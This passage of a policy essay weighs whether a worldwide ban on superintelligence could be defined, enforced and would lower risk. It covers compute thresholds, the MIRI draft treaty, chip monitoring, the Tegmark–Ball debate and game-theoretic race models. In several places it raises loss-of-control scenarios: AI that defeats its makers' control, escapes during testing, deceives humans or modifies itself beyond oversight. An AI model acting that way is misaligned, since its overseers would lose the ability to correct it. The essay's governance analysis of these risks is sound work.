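Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a future in which people mostly control AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that they exclude superintelligent AI from this picture, calling the idea "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Their account of weaker systems can therefore support the view that nobody will build a superintelligence, but it can't show that one would be safe. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI would spread slowly, that people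 could rely on control without alignment, and that policymakers can give low priority to risks they consider speculative.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since clarified their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stressing that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. A more important change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The original essay held that AI's effects would be slow even if progress in methods could be sped up arbitrarily. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defended the framework, but said it applies "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects very different from past ones.

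Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but says he is not very worried about it. He argues that self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence are different things, and that none implies the others. A company might build a system that designs its own successor, but new medicines would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. He also reports that the accuracy of AI agents rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that completes 70% of tasks is useful if it always completes the same ones, but much less useful if it might fail at any task.

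These are good reasons to expect the economy to change gradually, but weaker reasons to expect safety, because a system that could defeat its makers' attempts to control it could act without waiting for procedures such as clinical trials.

By November, METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic had strengthened the case for preparing for a discontinuity. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is wary of that estimate, noting METR's close ties to the industry and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public that month. Even if the estimate is right, a doubling of speed on well-specified tasks inside one company is not yet the discontinuity Narayanan has in mind, though it makes one harder to dismiss than it was in April 2025.

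Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the latest restatement in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and the most capable models to remain widely available. They are founding a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had produced. They want resilience to become the central defence, with alignment as one part of a broad portfolio. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but criticise people who rely mainly on slowing the growth of AI's abilities for ignoring everything else that limits its effects.

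Their view is hard to reconcile with the comparison with electricity in 1880. Narayanan thinks that AI's economic potential already exists, and that society would realise it over a couple of decades even if the models stopped improving. If so, a ban on superintelligence would cost far less than the growth models suggest. Opponents of a ban can argue that further progress in AI will soon drive nearly all growth, or that the main obstacles to growth are outside the laboratory, but each argument weakens the other.

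### The record of blocked changes

Robin Hanson makes the most general argument of this kind in *This Time Is Always Different*. He puts AI in the same class as the many huge changes of recent centuries, nearly all of which were unprecedented in some respect. He says opponents have often blocked a change in some region for a time, and that on average this has gone badly for the region. Hanson accepts that each change probably carried a risk of huge losses, but he wants concrete reasons to think AI is unusually dangerous before he will support blocking it. He does not count claims that AI is faster, more powerful or more disruptive than earlier changes as such reasons.

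Early British motoring is an example of what he means. An 1865 law limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk in front of them. Parliament did not lift the main restrictions until 1896, and by then French and German firms led the new car industry.

This record is a reasonable starting point, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop a new technology. But it cannot settle whether a new technology might kill everyone, which is the point in dispute. If 99 big changes were beneficial and the hundredth killed everyone, the record would look perfect until the hundredth, and nobody would be left to correct it afterwards. Gyges, who also puts AI in a familiar class, accepts that it may be more dangerous than physics or biology. That difference of degree can be decisive if it means that nobody would survive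 a disaster.

Hanson's evidence also comes from regional bans, as one of his readers pointed out. The British could see from France what they were missing and change their minds. Under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, nobody would have such a comparison, so a mistaken ban might last longer. But if the ban held everywhere, no country could gain an advantage by ignoring the danger. The old car laws show that one government can hold back a technology at home for 30 years, but they are little help in judging whether a worldwide ban would hold, because Britain never tried to stop the French and the Germans.

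## Whether a ban could be defined and enforced

A law against superintelligence has to tell developers in advance what they may not make, but researchers disagree about what would count, and there is no unit for measuring it. The old limits of 300 volts and four miles an hour may have been foolish, but anyone with a voltmeter or a stopwatch could check whether somebody had broken them. Some opponents think the difficulty of defining superintelligence is enough reason to reject a ban without weighing its risks and benefits.

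### The objection that nobody can write the law

thezvi reports that Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said any workable version of the October 2025 statement "would not feel nice to sign". People readily agree that nobody should build something that might kill everyone, but they would find it harder to agree on which computers inspectors may examine or who may punish a country that refuses. thezvi answers that a policy of building superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible would not feel nice to sign either.

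Max Tegmark replied to Ball that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought child labour much easier to restrict than superintelligence. He is right, since an inspector can find out how old a child is. But Tegmark's argument depends only on the weaker claim that people may settle on an aim before the wording.

The two men then debated the question in late 2025. In the transcript, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball imagines an AI system that has largely solved mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than any human, and speeds up science, including AI research. He guesses that such a system will exist by roughly 2030 and will not pose the dangers Tegmark fears, and he asks why it would not count as superintelligent. He thinks most people would want this system, and that a statute broad enough to stop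 a dangerous superintelligence would stop it too.

Ball also thinks that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. A ban that ends when scientists agree on safety would therefore have to let some group build it, and that group would have a monopoly, perhaps as part of a "global governmental cartel". Ball considers such a monopoly dangerous in itself, so he objects more to a ban "until proven safe" than to a permanent one. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence, though thezvi doubts that he would have.

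Jerry Kaplan takes the objection further in Persuasion. He argues that no test distinguishes today's AI from superintelligence, or research that leads towards it from research that does not, so the only effective ban would stop all related research and take the most advanced present systems off the market.

However, laws often set a precise limit on something that varies by degree. Most American states forbid driving with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Some people drive badly at 0.05% and a few drive tolerably at 0.09%, but legislators accept these mistakes because police can measure alcohol and it tracks the danger well enough. Kaplan's objection shows that a ban would need a measurable stand-in for superintelligence, but not that every stand-in would be useless. The existing proposals offer several to compare.

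### Three ways to draw the line

Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 computing operations to train a system called Euler. Euler surpasses every human in mathematics and programming, but it negotiates poorly, forgets what it did last month, and could not run a laboratory or a business. The table applies the main definitions to it.

| What the line depends on | Wording | Would it cover Euler? |
|---|---|---|
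| Ability (October 2025 statement) | "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | No |
| Ability (Sanders and Casar's summary) | "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Arguable |
| Ability to overpower humanity (same summary) | "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | Nobody could be sure |
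| Computing used in training (MIRI researchers) | More than 10^24 operations | Yes |

The October 2025 wording, from the statement's introduction, sets a very high bar. Jeffrey Ladish, a signatory whom thezvi quotes, reads it as meaning AI that can outthink people in persuasion, hacking, research and politics, not only in mathematics and coding. Euler would be legal under this definition, which avoids Ball's complaint about banning useful systems. But if Euler's programming skill helped the company build a true superintelligence a few months later, the law would apply only at that last step, when it might be too late to enforce it.

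Sanders and Casar set a much lower bar in their summary of 3 September 2026. A system need only "match" human performance, and the summary does not specify whether that means an average person or the best expert. It also covers systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. A prosecutor could argue that mathematics and programming are a broad range of tasks, since they include engineering, finance and code-breaking. Euler would be legal on the more demanding reading, but even ordinary chatbots might already be illegal on the least demanding one. The bill the sponsors unveiled on 23 September seems narrower and would probably not cover Euler, because Stan describes it as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

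The second half of the sponsors' definition is closer to the reason for a ban. It would cover a system that was very good at hacking and persuasion but bad at poetry, which a test of general ability might miss. It would be hard to apply, though. Researchers can safely test whether Euler can break into a copy of a power company's network, but testing whether it could disempower humanity would create the risk the law is meant to prevent. A prosecutor would have to convince a jury that the ability existed although nobody had ever seen it used. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and this one carries up to 20 years in prison.

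In the summary, disempowering humanity includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government." Undermining is a much lower standard than overthrowing, and a superhuman AI programmer that could steal state secrets might meet it.

Lawmakers can make a ban less vague by listing warning signs. Roll Call reports that Casar stressed the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Euler could probably rewrite parts of its own software, which might be enough to put it under the ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. Stan describes one of these traits, a system's ability to modify its own functions,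 only as a warning sign for the new department to watch for. Reason's objection is much stronger if the signs trigger a ban rather than an inspection.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took the opposite approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that would create a testing programme but not ban superintelligence. Their definition requires three characteristics: the system can work on its own for long periods towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed people in most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Euler would not count because it fails the second test. Requiring all three excludes harmless systems, but it also lets a developer dispute each one separately.

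Limits on computing avoid these arguments and answer the complaint that the law cannot identify its target in advance, because a developer knows before training begins roughly how many operations it will take. But the number of operations measures the computing used to train a system, not what the system can do. A mediocre chatbot trained with as much computing as Euler would be equally illegal. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations according to Scher and colleagues, so the MIRI limit would prohibit training their equals from scratch. Yet a company that found a way to produce Euler with 9 × 10^23 operations would be under the limit.

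The choice of limit is partly guesswork. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill treats systems trained with more than 10^26 operations as advanced, and the Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on systems above 10^25. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

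### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues' plan of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition that any other country could join. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts a very similar plan into legal language. Under the first plan, a council of the two powers would run the coalition at first, while the draft treaty would put a council of fifteen countries in charge, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members.

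The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but enforcement would hardly depend on this definition. Anyone who broke the limits on training without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would therefore have to prove only that a company exceeded the limits, not what its system could do or what its engineers intended.

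Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report its plan beforehand and hand over the training code, and inspectors could examine the data. If the new international agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, unless the agency had asked for more time. The agency could also halt the training later if the system showed worrying abilities. Below 10^22, developers would need no permission.

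People could keep using existing models. To stop companies from improving those models instead of training new ones, the draft treaty sets a lower cap of 10^23 operations on further training. If the company had finished Euler before the treaty took effect, it could keep running Euler but could not improve it much.

These limits would be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the chips were. Countries would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more combined computing power than sixteen H100s and move it to a registered site. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

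The figure of sixteen makes sense given the limits on training. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second. If it achieves half of that in practice, sixteen H100s need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. A thousand H100s reach 10^24 in 23 days. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost roughly $1.1 million, so the ban would affect universities and small companies as well as large companies.

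At the registered sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need regular physical access at first, because tamper-resistant devices that could check this inside each chip are still at an early stage of development. The draft treaty also asks countries to avoid keeping AI chips in the same buildings as unrelated computers, and to choose sites that inspectors can reach within 12 hours of an international airport.

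The most unusual part of the plan is a limit on research. A cap on computing alone would let AI keep improving through better methods, so Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to check. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it could be done because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview those people, protect whistleblowers, and allow medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods. Work on specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

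Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. *If Anyone Builds It* treats even one superintelligence built by an outsider as about as dangerous as a massive nuclear exchange. Disrupting the project is consistent with MIRI's view of the risk, but an outsider that did not share that view might regard it as an unprovoked attack.

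Scher and colleagues are fairly open about the drawbacks. Countries would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets. Industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments would also gain powers to monitor computing and track researchers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer this last worry by arguing that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. But that would happen only if someone managed to align it, which MIRI considers unlikely. The argument should therefore appeal more to readers hopeful about alignment than to those who share MIRI's main fear.

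Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. They admit that this would let a country that renounced the agreement start training almost at once. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving others much longer to respond.

Their plan only partly answers Ball's fear of a monopoly. They list a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. Such a project would resemble the specially authorised group that worries Ball, though it would begin only after years of successful alignment research.

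### Making developers prove safety

In Shapira's debate, Tegmark told Ball that the law does not need to define superintelligence. He said legislators should list the harms that society will not accept and require developers to show independent experts that a powerful system will not cause them. For example, a developer might have to show that its system would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons and that people could keep it under control. If the developer could not make a convincing case that the system would not overthrow the US government, the regulator would reject the application, and the developer could reapply with a better case.

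He compared this with how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects around 1960. A law against medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would be a poor response, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. Regulators require clinical trials that look for any serious side effect. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies, nearly all of them outside the United States, although Tegmark said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. Few American babies were harmed because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety, which supports his argument better than his own account does.

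This approach handles Euler more sensibly than a limit on computing. If its developer could show that Euler would not help anyone attack computer networks and that people could reliably shut it down, Euler could go on sale however much computing its training had taken. If not, Euler would stay off the market, even if everyone agreed it was not superintelligent.

Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban, and Tegmark largely agreed. A licensing system might still have the same result as a ban if no developer could meet the standard.

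Ball then objected that safety regulators seldom ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation authorities require many positive statements about an aircraft's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a certain standard, rather than proof that the aircraft will never crash. Ball could not see what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything.

Tegmark answered with the example of nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years but may choose any design that meets this target. This shows that a regulator can limit risk without choosing the technology. But engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and an AI model has no such parts with known failure rates. Until researchers find a comparable way to calculate the risk from superintelligence,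 such a target would amount to a ban. Tegmark would accept that result because he wants nobody to build superintelligence before people can control it.

Ball's political objection is harder to answer. Useful AI will threaten many established businesses and professions, and he expects them to use any approval system to protect themselves, for instance by demanding proof that a model will not cause job losses. A law could restrict the regulator to catastrophic harm, but Ball doubts that democratic politics would keep its mandate that narrow. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives this doubt some support, because it counts a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets" as an adverse AI incident, alongside loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure.

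Ball prefers to regulate how people use AI. He said American officials inspect the restaurant that serves a sandwich, not the computers it used to order the ham. To prevent AI-designed pathogens, governments can require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Courts can make developers pay for harm, and detailed standards can follow over a decade or more, once people have experience. Ball accepted Tegmark's suggestion that superintelligence might arrive before those standards do. He also accepted that compensation is useless if everyone is dead. DNA screening is a good defence against terrorists, but it would do little to stop a system that escaped from its developer and had other ways to cause harm.

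Tegmark's comparison with medicines has a gap, because a drug company tests a new drug on volunteers before it asks for approval to sell it. Approval at that stage would come too late for a system that could escape during testing. The reactor model is safer in this respect, because the builder needs permission before construction starts. But the regulator would then have to decide which projects need permission before anyone knows what they will produce. Tegmark can avoid defining superintelligence, but he would almost certainly still need a threshold for requiring permission, and the most practical one is probably the amount of computing a project uses.

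### Finding the chips and the data centres

To enforce any limit based on computing power, governments would have to find the computers. Miotti thinks they can, because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips, and the data centres that train leading models use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025 using only free satellite pictures.

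Kaplan replies in Persuasion that a data centre might instead be mining bitcoin, processing Amazon orders, streaming films or running Zoom meetings. Kaplan compares assuming that every large one is building superintelligence to assuming that all speedboats off South America carry drugs. This is a fair objection to relying on satellites alone. But coastguards stop and search suspicious speedboats, and inspectors could similarly use satellite pictures to decide which data centres to visit, then check whether they held AI chips. Bitcoin miners use chips that are useless for training AI, and most online shopping runs on ordinary processors.

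Kaplan's objection is stronger once inspectors are inside a data center. A company can use the same AI chips to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, and nobody can tell which by looking at the racks. Inspectors would have to examine what the chips were calculating, so the MIRI plan needs much more intrusive checks than a count of buildings. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect because they can weigh and measure the material.

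Smaller computing sites are also harder to detect. To complete 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer needs about 23,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed, which would use tens of megawatts and be hard to hide. To complete 10^24 in about three weeks, it needs only a thousand, which would draw a little over a megawatt and fit in an unremarkable industrial building. The smallest group of chips that the draft treaty would make countries register, such as three standard servers with eight H100s each, uses about as much electricity as two dozen American homes. Miotti's satellites would be good at finding the largest of these sites but nearly useless for the other two, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants. A low limit on training gives a larger margin of safety but is much harder to police.

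Many chips are already in private hands, and a coalition that tracked only new ones would miss them. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and inspectors found 99.9% of them, the 10,000 they missed could complete 10^24 operations in less than three days, or 10^26 in about eight months. The supply chain is also a less complete barrier than Miotti suggests, because China designs and makes some AI chips of its own.

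### When less computing is enough

These numbers hold only if a dangerous system needs as much computing next year as it does now. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability had been falling to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a system that needs 23,000 chips today would need fewer than 900 after three years, and the site housing it would shrink from one visible from space to one that looks like a warehouse. Progress can also come in jumps. The same study estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind present language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

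The rate was probably higher by late 2026. If Cotra is right that the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic implies algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, the computing needed would fall each year to between a ninth and a twenty-seventh of the previous year's amount, and the three years would shrink to between twelve and eighteen months. METR's estimate is rough, so these figures are more useful as a warning than a forecast. Miotti treats the shrinking need for computing as a reason to act soon.

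Without limits on research, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and Scher and colleagues expect that home computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Supporters of a ban therefore have to choose between restricting some research now, intruding much further into private life later, and letting the ban lapse. A cap on giant data centres that leaves research free would probably work for a few years.

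The limits on research have become harder to check since 2025. Scher and colleagues planned to check them by monitoring a fairly small number of skilled people, but AI systems now do part of that research. A handful of people with a system like Euler might improve training methods without hiring any of the experts whom inspectors were interviewing. The plan mainly controls training, so it would let the company keep running Euler. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and wrote that once somebody has trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new systems, which would require more invasive measures than the ones in their plan.

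## Whether a ban would lower the risk

A ban might increase the risk even if governments could write and enforce it, for example by stopping careful developers while careless ones carried on. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the October 2025 proposal futile and potentially dangerous. Many opponents of a ban fear that China would overtake the United States if the United States stopped.

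A ban that stops only careful developers could raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's first superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless developer's would have a 30% chance, and the careful developer is 80% likely to finish first. Without a ban, the overall risk is 14% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%). If a ban stops only the careful developer, the risk becomes 30% times the chance that the careless one succeeds before anyone finds a safe method. The ban lowers the risk if that chance is below about 47% and raises it if the chance is higher.

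The careless developer's chances of building superintelligence might well fall if the leader stopped. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that catching up is easier than going first, partly because a follower can train its model on a leading model's answers or steal the leading model. A follower with nobody to copy would make slower progress. But a government that badly wanted superintelligence might still build it, so it matters whether rivals would want to stop too.

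### The race as a game between two states

Suppose two states can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 100, losing is worth −50, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to both. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If only one races, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and otherwise the racer wins. If neither races, both get 0.

If both states race, each has an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−1,000) + 0.8 × 25 = −180, where 25 is the average of the payoffs for winning and losing. If only one races, its expected payoff is 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 100 = −10, and its rival's is 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × (−50) = −145. The table also gives the results if a catastrophe is counted as −100 instead of −1,000.

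| Who races | Catastrophe at −1,000: A, B | Catastrophe at −100: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A | −10, −145 | 80, −55 |
| Only B | −145, −10 | −55, 80 |
| Both | −180, −180 | 0, 0 |

If catastrophe is valued at −1,000, each state does better by pausing, whatever the other does. If B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing and −10 by racing. If B races, A gets −145 by pausing and −180 by racing. If catastrophe is valued at −100, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. A then gets 80 by racing instead of 0 by pausing if B pauses, and 0 instead of −55 if B races.

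A treaty would help most between these two cases. If a catastrophe is worth −500, racing is still best for each state separately, but each gets −80 if both race and 0 if both pause. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in this example it covers catastrophes worth between −100 and −650. If the catastrophe is milder than −100, the states have no reason to want a treaty, and if it is worse than −900, each would pause without one.

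The numbers represent each government's beliefs, which may differ. If A puts catastrophe at −1,000 and B puts it at −100, B will race and A will pause, so the less worried state builds superintelligence. Opponents of a ban fear this outcome, and it can happen even when the worried state is right about the danger.

Pausing alone also looks attractive in this example because it halves the risk. If one racer were as dangerous as two, with a 20% chance of catastrophe in either case, A would get −240 by pausing while B raced and −180 by racing too. A would still prefer to pause if B paused, so each state would want to pause only if it trusted the other to do the same.

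### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a more general version of this game. They were answering critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which had warned that a US-only moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 statement.

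In Roussel and colleagues' model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be greater than 1. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. They chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers, though the surveys don't ask about racing. A state that pauses goes more slowly, but if it still wins, there is no risk of catastrophe.

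In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) between two equally capable states, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% under the paper's standard settings. Pausing is worth 0.5, while racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. The two are equal when C is about 1.6, so a state that expects its rival to pause should also pause if C is higher than that.

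Pausing while the rival races is harder to justify, because the pausing state's chance of winning falls to 18% and it still faces most of the danger from its rival. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for equally capable states:

| Setting | C above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, with luck mattering twice as much | 0.8 | 2.2 |
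| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, both states would be content to pause together, but either would race if it expected the other to. Diplomacy and inspections could do the most good in this situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust".

If one state were more capable and would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, it would stop racing on its own once C passed about 1.4, because it could probably win safely anyway. Its weaker rival would keep racing until C passed about 3.6, even if the leader had paused. American opponents of a ban predict roughly this behavior from China, but in the model the leader is still right to pause.

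The paper refutes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. It helps much less in judging whether real governments are above the thresholds. A C of 1.6 seems easy to reach if catastrophe means extinction, since few leaders would say that extinction is only 1.6 times as bad as supremacy is good. But people who want to race usually think that catastrophe is unlikely, and their view is hard to represent in the model, which ties the speed gained by racing to the risk taken. If racing carried only a 1% risk but still gave the same speed advantage, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 38.

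Assuming that a pause is perfectly safe also favours the moratorium. In practice, a pause would leave some risk, and a permanent ban would prevent either state from winning. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more countries. They also assume that the harm from a catastrophe has one objective value that both states know, though they suggest that later work should let beliefs differ.

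They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### What governments believe about the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a bad choice even for the likely winner. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

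They then revise the numbers in three steps. The value of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. It might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got that far. The value of holding back together rises from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own. After these changes, each side does best to hold back if the other does.

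The numbers only illustrate an order of preference, so the strength of the argument depends on the reasons for each step. The strongest reason is that aligning AI with its makers' wishes would remove only one of the dangers. A country with a perfectly obedient AGI might still use it to take over the world, or might provoke a rival into attacking first. People might also gradually hand so much authority to AI systems that they could no longer take it back.

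Even in the final version, a state whose rival races gets a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing makes a race more likely. They assume that governments' beliefs can still change, and that leaders who understood the dangers would want to cooperate.

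In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this reasoning to the United States and China. They warn that if the United States races, it could lose to China, start a war, or help create a superintelligence that nobody controls. A race could lead to war if it encouraged governments to automate nuclear decisions, or made one side fear that the other would soon be able to destroy its nuclear weapons. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is an obvious place for such a crisis.

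In their view, China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but it might start if Americans kept insisting that a race was under way. They note that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. This is reasonable evidence against an all-out race, but it does not show what Chinese leaders are planning in private. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive also announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

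Many officials will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That makes a preventive war less likely, because a government that does not believe in superintelligence will not bomb data centres to stop it, but it also makes governments less careful about losing control of AI.

Neither paper argues specifically for a ban. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would accept agreed safety rules or a joint decision not to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to undermine any restrictions in the long run. They have more hope for safety research, and want countries to share the results even with rivals, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The agreement among the three papers is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because Dung is an author of all of them.

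### The power to enforce a ban

A lasting ban would have to become more intrusive as dangerous systems needed less computing power, so some opponents conclude that it would require something like a worldwide police state. Supporters reply that voters and governments would give up the ban long before they accepted that. If so, tyranny is less of a concern, but the ban might not last.

Power can also become concentrated without a ban. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to win the race partly because a hostile state with superintelligence might make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could equally help a dictator at home. An agency that can enter data centres and stop training runs is powerful, but much less powerful than the owner of an obedient superintelligence would be. The objection is therefore strongest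 against the authorised monopoly that Dean Ball fears.

### Computing that piles up during a pause

Chipmakers and researchers may keep working during a pause on large training runs. Suppose that each year the supply of AI chips doubles and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. After four years there would be 16 times as many chips, and each would achieve 81 times as much. The first training run after the pause could then have the equivalent of about 1,300 times the computing of the last one before it.

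*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps like this, because they leave developers much less time to see what a system is doing, work out how to improve it and intervene. If that is right, a pause could replace fairly safe, gradual progress with the most dangerous kind.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, and track new chips. A government could also lift a pause in stages. If it tripled the computing limit every six months, the same 1,300-fold increase would take more than three years. But lifting the pause in stages helps only if it ends as planned, because if a treaty collapsed, every country would have a reason to use all its chips at once.

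Some supporters of a pause consider this problem minor. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that letting AI systems do AI research without people will accelerate progress far more than stockpiled chips would. If so, gradual progress would end in a jump even without a pause, and the objection would be much weaker.

### Safety research without newer models

Another common objection to a ban is that researchers learn to control AI by studying the most advanced models, and results from weak models may not apply to strong ones. AI systems may also do much of the safety research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but it reportedly broke that promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

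Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that researchers also need time with each model. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is current for half as long, so researchers learn less from it. Governments also need time to pass laws and negotiate agreements, and better AI can speed that up only a little.

They add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use if nobody can act on the results. They borrow a simple picture from Joe Carlsmith, in which every developer has a level of AI ability it can handle safely and a level it has reached. Tests can show that the second is about to exceed the first, but somebody must then be able to stop development.

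These points make a good case for slower progress and for the ability to halt, but a weaker one for halting completely, because however long a halt lasted, researchers could study only the models already permitted. They would probably learn a lot in the first few years and less after that. A limit that rose as safety methods improved would suit this argument better than a fixed one.

### Temporary halts that last

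Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate whose participants could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse. People disagree partly because nobody knows how long a pause would last. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but it resumed three years later. Several countries turned their moratoriums on human cloning into permanent law.

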